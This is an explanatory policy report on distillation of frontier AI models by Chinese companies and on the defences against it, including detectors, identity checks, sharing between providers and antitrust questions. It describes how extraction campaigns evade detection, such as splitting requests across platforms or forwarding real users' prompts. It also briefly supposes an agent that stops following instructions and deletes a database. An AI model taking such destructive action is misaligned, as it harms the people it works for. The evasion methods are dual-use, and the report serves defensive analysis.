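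Failing to find a watermark in a model is weak evidence that it wasn't distilled. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) showed that a copier could remove an inherited watermark while the student kept most of what it had learned. Code is also harder to watermark than prose, because there are fewer tokens to choose between. Like an offline audit, watermarks can support a lawsuit or a public accusation after the student exists, but they don't limit what it learns. They work best against copiers who don't expect them.

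### What legitimate customers pay

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The October and November defences shift some of that burden from the provider to its customers.

Mistaken blocks are the most obvious drawback. A coding agent may send 50 requests to complete one task, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 5% of tasks would have at least one mistaken block if the errors are independent. If the errors cluster, a few customers would get most of the blocks. Anthropic's stated rate is below 0.1%, so 5% is an upper estimate, and a well-designed agent can often rephrase a blocked request and continue.

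These blocks would cost the average customer little. If a company spends $50,000 a month on equally priced requests and Anthropic wrongly blocks and bills one in a thousand, the company loses $50. The charge could be more noticeable late in a long task, when each request includes the whole conversation and costs much more than the first. The customer also pays for another attempt.

Tying reasoning to its conversation affects customers whom no classifier has flagged. Developers often shorten old messages to save money. For example, an agent might read a long error log and later replace it with a two-line summary. With OpenAI's newer models, this makes the API discard all the reasoning that came after the log. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more tokens and time and can lead to a worse answer. Changing some settings partway through a conversation has the same effect.

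OpenAI advises developers to add new messages without rewriting old ones, and it offers a tool for shortening a conversation without losing the later reasoning. Some of Anthropic's customers also had to change their software. Developers make most of these changes only once, whereas a mistaken block can happen on any request. But a developer who uses several companies' models must follow each company's rules for editing conversations.

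Businesses that resell direct access to OpenAI's models must now also get OpenAI's approval in advance, while companies that only build the models into a feature of their own app don't need it. This requirement burdens the kind of business that extractors have used to conceal themselves, but it burdens honest resellers too.

The loss of visible reasoning is the hardest drawback to measure. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents that work with little human help. A trace doesn't always reflect what a model is doing, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Someone reading the trace may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database, rather than finding out afterwards from its actions.

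Summaries preserve part of this benefit, and a provider can monitor the full trace itself. But the provider doesn't know everything a customer would consider a mistake. A hospital might want its scheduling agent to stop as soon as it considers moving a particular patient's operation, and a general summary may leave that thought out. Details like this also make a full trace better training material than a summary.

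## What can no single provider see?

The detectors and restrictions described so far act on requests that an extractor sends. But some companies have sent Claude questions that ordinary people wrote, and others have obtained Claude's answers without sending it any requests.

### Requests from real users

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. The customers had chosen Moonshot's Kimi model and thought Kimi was answering. Moonshot showed them Claude's answers, saved at least some of the exchanges, and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, an average of only six a day per account, which is light use even for one person. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

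DeepSeek also forwarded requests from selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi's users received Claude's answers. Xiaomi had offered a free trial of one MiMo model, and most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the trial to collect material for distillation, though companies also use free trials to attract customers.

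An auditor has little chance of recognising such requests by subject or wording, because real users wrote them. In Khilar's simulations, both detectors missed almost every campaign made up of ordinary users' prompts, though a student model learned less mathematics from those prompts. This drawback is probably smaller for coding, since programmers submit real bugs along with their project files and test results. Forwarding also gives the extractor a steady supply of varied prompts that it would otherwise have to write or buy.

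Attempts to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning are still unusual enough to notice. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered it in a separate step after Claude had answered. The new limits on moving reasoning between conversations are meant to block that step, but they don't stop Moonshot from saving the customer's original question and Claude's final answer.

Forwarding also changes who is harmed when a provider reacts. If Anthropic had given Moonshot's accounts subtly worse answers, some of those answers would have gone to people who had chosen Kimi and didn't know their queries were being forwarded.

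### Copying without sending a query

According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The people in those conversations had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which recorded the exchanges and sold them. These users wanted the answers for their own use, and the copying began only after the answers had left Anthropic. Even with a perfect record of the queries it received, Anthropic could not see who later bought the answers.

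Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the market that makes such sales possible. Proxy services sell access to Claude in China for as little as 10% of the official price. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, most of whom have no interest in training a model. Proxy operators can save everything that passes through their services. Several Chinese developers say that operators make their real profit from these logs, but Qian could not verify that operators sell the logs systematically. Anthropic's later account of SenseTime indicates that at least one AI company bought such logs, but it does not establish how common these purchases are.

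Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting, because some proxies secretly substitute a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at the German security research centre CISPA, who found that this was widespread. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84% through the official API. A student trained on transcripts from such a service would learn from a much weaker teacher than its developer had paid for.

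MiniMax went further and built a proxy service through a shell company, according to Anthropic. The service doesn't disclose its link to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. This is plausible, but a business that only wanted to sell hard-to-get American models would also have little reason to offer Chinese ones that its customers can already use. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations the service collected.

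Copying can also continue after the original extractor has finished. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that Chinese companies often release their models' parameters for anyone to download. If such a model has learned from Claude, another developer can download it and generate as much training data as it likes on its own computers. A model trained on that data gains some of Claude's skill without its developer sending a query to any American company.

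### Campaigns in several pieces

Even when an extractor sends queries, each provider may receive only some of them. Zhipu, for example, turned public data on software vulnerabilities into security puzzles. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade solutions, which came from another American company's best model. Neither company's records contained the whole process, because the other company received requests to solve puzzles and Anthropic received requests to grade answers produced elsewhere.

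Anthropic reported in February that proxy services spread their Claude requests across its own API and the cloud platforms that resell the model. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that some aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, automatically obscure information about the user. A cloud company may know who paid for an account without knowing that the account's prompts resemble those of a campaign on another platform.

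This division makes pooling less effective. In the earlier example, the provider pooled 100 requests from each group and investigated after five flags, so it caught 98% of extractors even though its detector flagged only 10% of their requests. If an extractor spreads those 100 requests evenly over five platforms, each sees 20 and has only a 4% chance of reaching five flags. Investigating after three flags would raise each platform's chance of catching the extractor to 32% and add only about one false alarm per million legitimate groups, if the errors are independent. But if one platform catches the extractor and doesn't alert the others, it stops only a fifth of the campaign.

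Besides better detection and altered answers, the agencies' joint advisory therefore recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators share intelligence to find campaigns spread among them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise this sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

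### What competitors can tell one another

Companies can find a shared extractor without exchanging their customers' conversations. According to Just Security, CNAS suggests sharing details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns of behaviour and *hashed* prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts always produce the same code, so two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. This would work for a fixed instruction like the one Alibaba's software added to its requests. It would not help much with Moonshot's forwarded requests, because thousands of people wrote them. Shared payment or network details are more promising for those requests.

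Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information to detect distillation. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that members also tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around safeguards, but that only members receive this information. Amazon and Meta also belong to the forum, but SpaceX's AI business and smaller developers do not, so an extractor that uses non-members' models may leave clues that members never receive.

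The forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both forbid customers to build competing models. The antitrust concern is that if the largest AI companies shared a list of suspected distillers and all refused to serve them, they could shut out a small rival that had done nothing wrong.

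Sharing information is the easier case. Just Security says some of it is presumably legal already, but that companies' lawyers are cautious because the law is unclear. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission made it less clear in late 2024, when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines would help, but they could not prevent lawsuits by private companies or under state law.

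Cybersecurity companies once had the same difficulty. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and in 2015 Congress put that protection into law. Just Security argues that the 2015 law doesn't cover the new AI risks. ArcaMax reports that the law's long-term renewal has stalled, partly because of political objections to CISA.

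A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect AI companies that share information about distillation or help one another to stop it. It covers distillation only by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and only when this poses a significant threat to national security. To use this protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for no other purpose. These conditions would make it harder to use the law against an American start-up. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

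Others doubt that companies need new protection. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. In April, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. It later dismissed a much broader request, for permission to slow AI development together, as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether such safety agreements need special treatment. This larger argument may have made it harder to settle whether companies can legally exchange payment details and hashed prompts.

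Sharing also spreads mistakes. A customer whom one company wrongly bans can move to another, unless both use the same list. SCSP warns that finding a proxy does not prove that all its customers are distilling. A list of proxy addresses would therefore cover many people who only wanted cheap access to a chatbot.

### Checking who the customer is

Companies can also ask customers to prove who they are. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. It now requests verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail.

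These identity checks cost an extractor the most per request when it sends few requests from each account. Qian mentions an earlier black market in which iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If a verified identity costs $30, Moonshot would have needed about $161,000 to verify its 5,380 accounts, or 54 cents for each request it forwarded in those ten days. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would have cost $105,000, but at their peak they sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, so even if every account had lasted only one day, the cost would have been 3.5 cents per request. Identity checks therefore work better with usage limits, which force an extractor to open more accounts.

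A check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be writing the prompts. For example, a proxy might use a key stolen from a legitimate company that would pass any check. Qian reports that suppliers also recruit people in poorer countries to complete the verification in person. Criminals can later reuse these people's faces and documents to open bank accounts or commit fraud in their names.

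Some honest customers also can't pass an identity check because they have no document that the provider accepts, and others don't want to send a picture of their face to an AI company. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve any business that is more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the business operates. The rule bars an extractor from getting access through a foreign subsidiary, but it also excludes honest businesses, such as a Chinese-owned hotel in Singapore that wants a chatbot for its guests.

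Qian gives a reason to want better identification that is unrelated to competition. A proxy hides a student who wants help with an essay just as it hides someone who wants help with a weapon, because the provider sees only the proxy.

### What an audit reveals about customers

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers did not know that Anthropic was receiving their data. One user, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, was using what seemed to be Kimi and asked it to analyse camera footage of a particular person in Chengdu. An engineer exposed working passwords and other credentials belonging to several Chinese companies. An IT worker who used DeepSeek revealed credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained the names and contact details of hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages.

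Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that the Chinese companies misused their customers' data, and says the practice probably breaks privacy laws. The cases also show how much an audit can uncover, since Anthropic could describe the footage and the credentials only because it had examined the requests that contained them. An American hospital or law firm that uses Claude might be equally uncomfortable with having its requests examined, even if Anthropic was looking for somebody else.

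Auditing a campaign that lasts for months also requires months of records, but some businesses have agreements that bar AI companies from keeping their prompts and answers. A provider can reduce this conflict by checking each request as it arrives and storing only the result. In the example with five platforms, the auditor needs only the number of requests from each group and the number of flags, not the text.

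A provider that keeps only such a record can't search the deleted prompts if it later learns of a new sign of extraction. If it bans an innocent customer, neither side can review the flagged requests to find out what went wrong, unless the customer kept a copy. A provider that promises not to keep logs therefore relies more on knowing who its customers are, so it collects identity documents instead of conversations.

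Sharing raises the same conflict on a larger scale. A hash conceals a long, unusual prompt well, but anyone who can guess a short prompt can hash it and check for a match. If companies exchanged hashes of whole prompts, each could find out whether another's customers had asked a particular question. Sharing only the hashes of prompts already linked to a campaign would expose fewer people but also reveal fewer new campaigns.

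### When one provider is stricter than another

Suppose an extractor collects a million exchanges a day from each of two companies with equally good models. One company then blocks 99% of the extractor's requests. If the extractor doesn't adapt, its total falls from 2 million exchanges a day to 1.01 million. If it moves the blocked requests to the other company, its total stays at 2 million, and the laxer company supplies almost twice as many exchanges as before. The stricter company would measure a 99% reduction in both cases.

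Stricter access achieves more when the company has a clear lead, because an extractor that has to switch models then learns from a weaker one. When Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, for example, it still got a capable teacher, but not its first choice. The benefit lasts only until a competitor with weaker safeguards releases a model as good as Fable.

Just Security therefore considers an agreement among companies to offer powerful new models only to trusted partners at first. If several companies have similar models, access to any one of them could be enough for a Chinese laboratory, so all of them would have to hold back. This kind of cooperation also carries the greatest legal risk. Competitors that agree to restrict what they sell may be breaking antitrust law whatever their reasons, and courts have not been very receptive to public safety arguments. The July bill would allow such delays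 if the companies notified the Department of Justice beforehand. Honest customers outside the trusted group would also have to wait.

Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, doubts that any measure short of a near-total ban would work. The gray market has many paying customers besides AI companies, so its suppliers have good reason to get around each new check. On this view, the logs used for distillation are a by-product of a trade that would continue even if no one used them for that purpose. Uren writes that the US government's brief export controls on Fable and Mythos in June probably did stop Chinese companies from distilling them, but only by keeping almost everyone else from using them too.

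This argument is strongest against the hope of ending distillation altogether. Sharing and identity checks can still increase price and delay, which matter more to a company that needs millions of answers from every new model than to a student who wants help with a program. They do less about transcripts that a vendor has already collected. Uren sees more promise in penalising particular companies, as Anthropic has also proposed. Penalties could hurt Alibaba, for example, which has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. But Reuters reported in June that the US government had held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with China.
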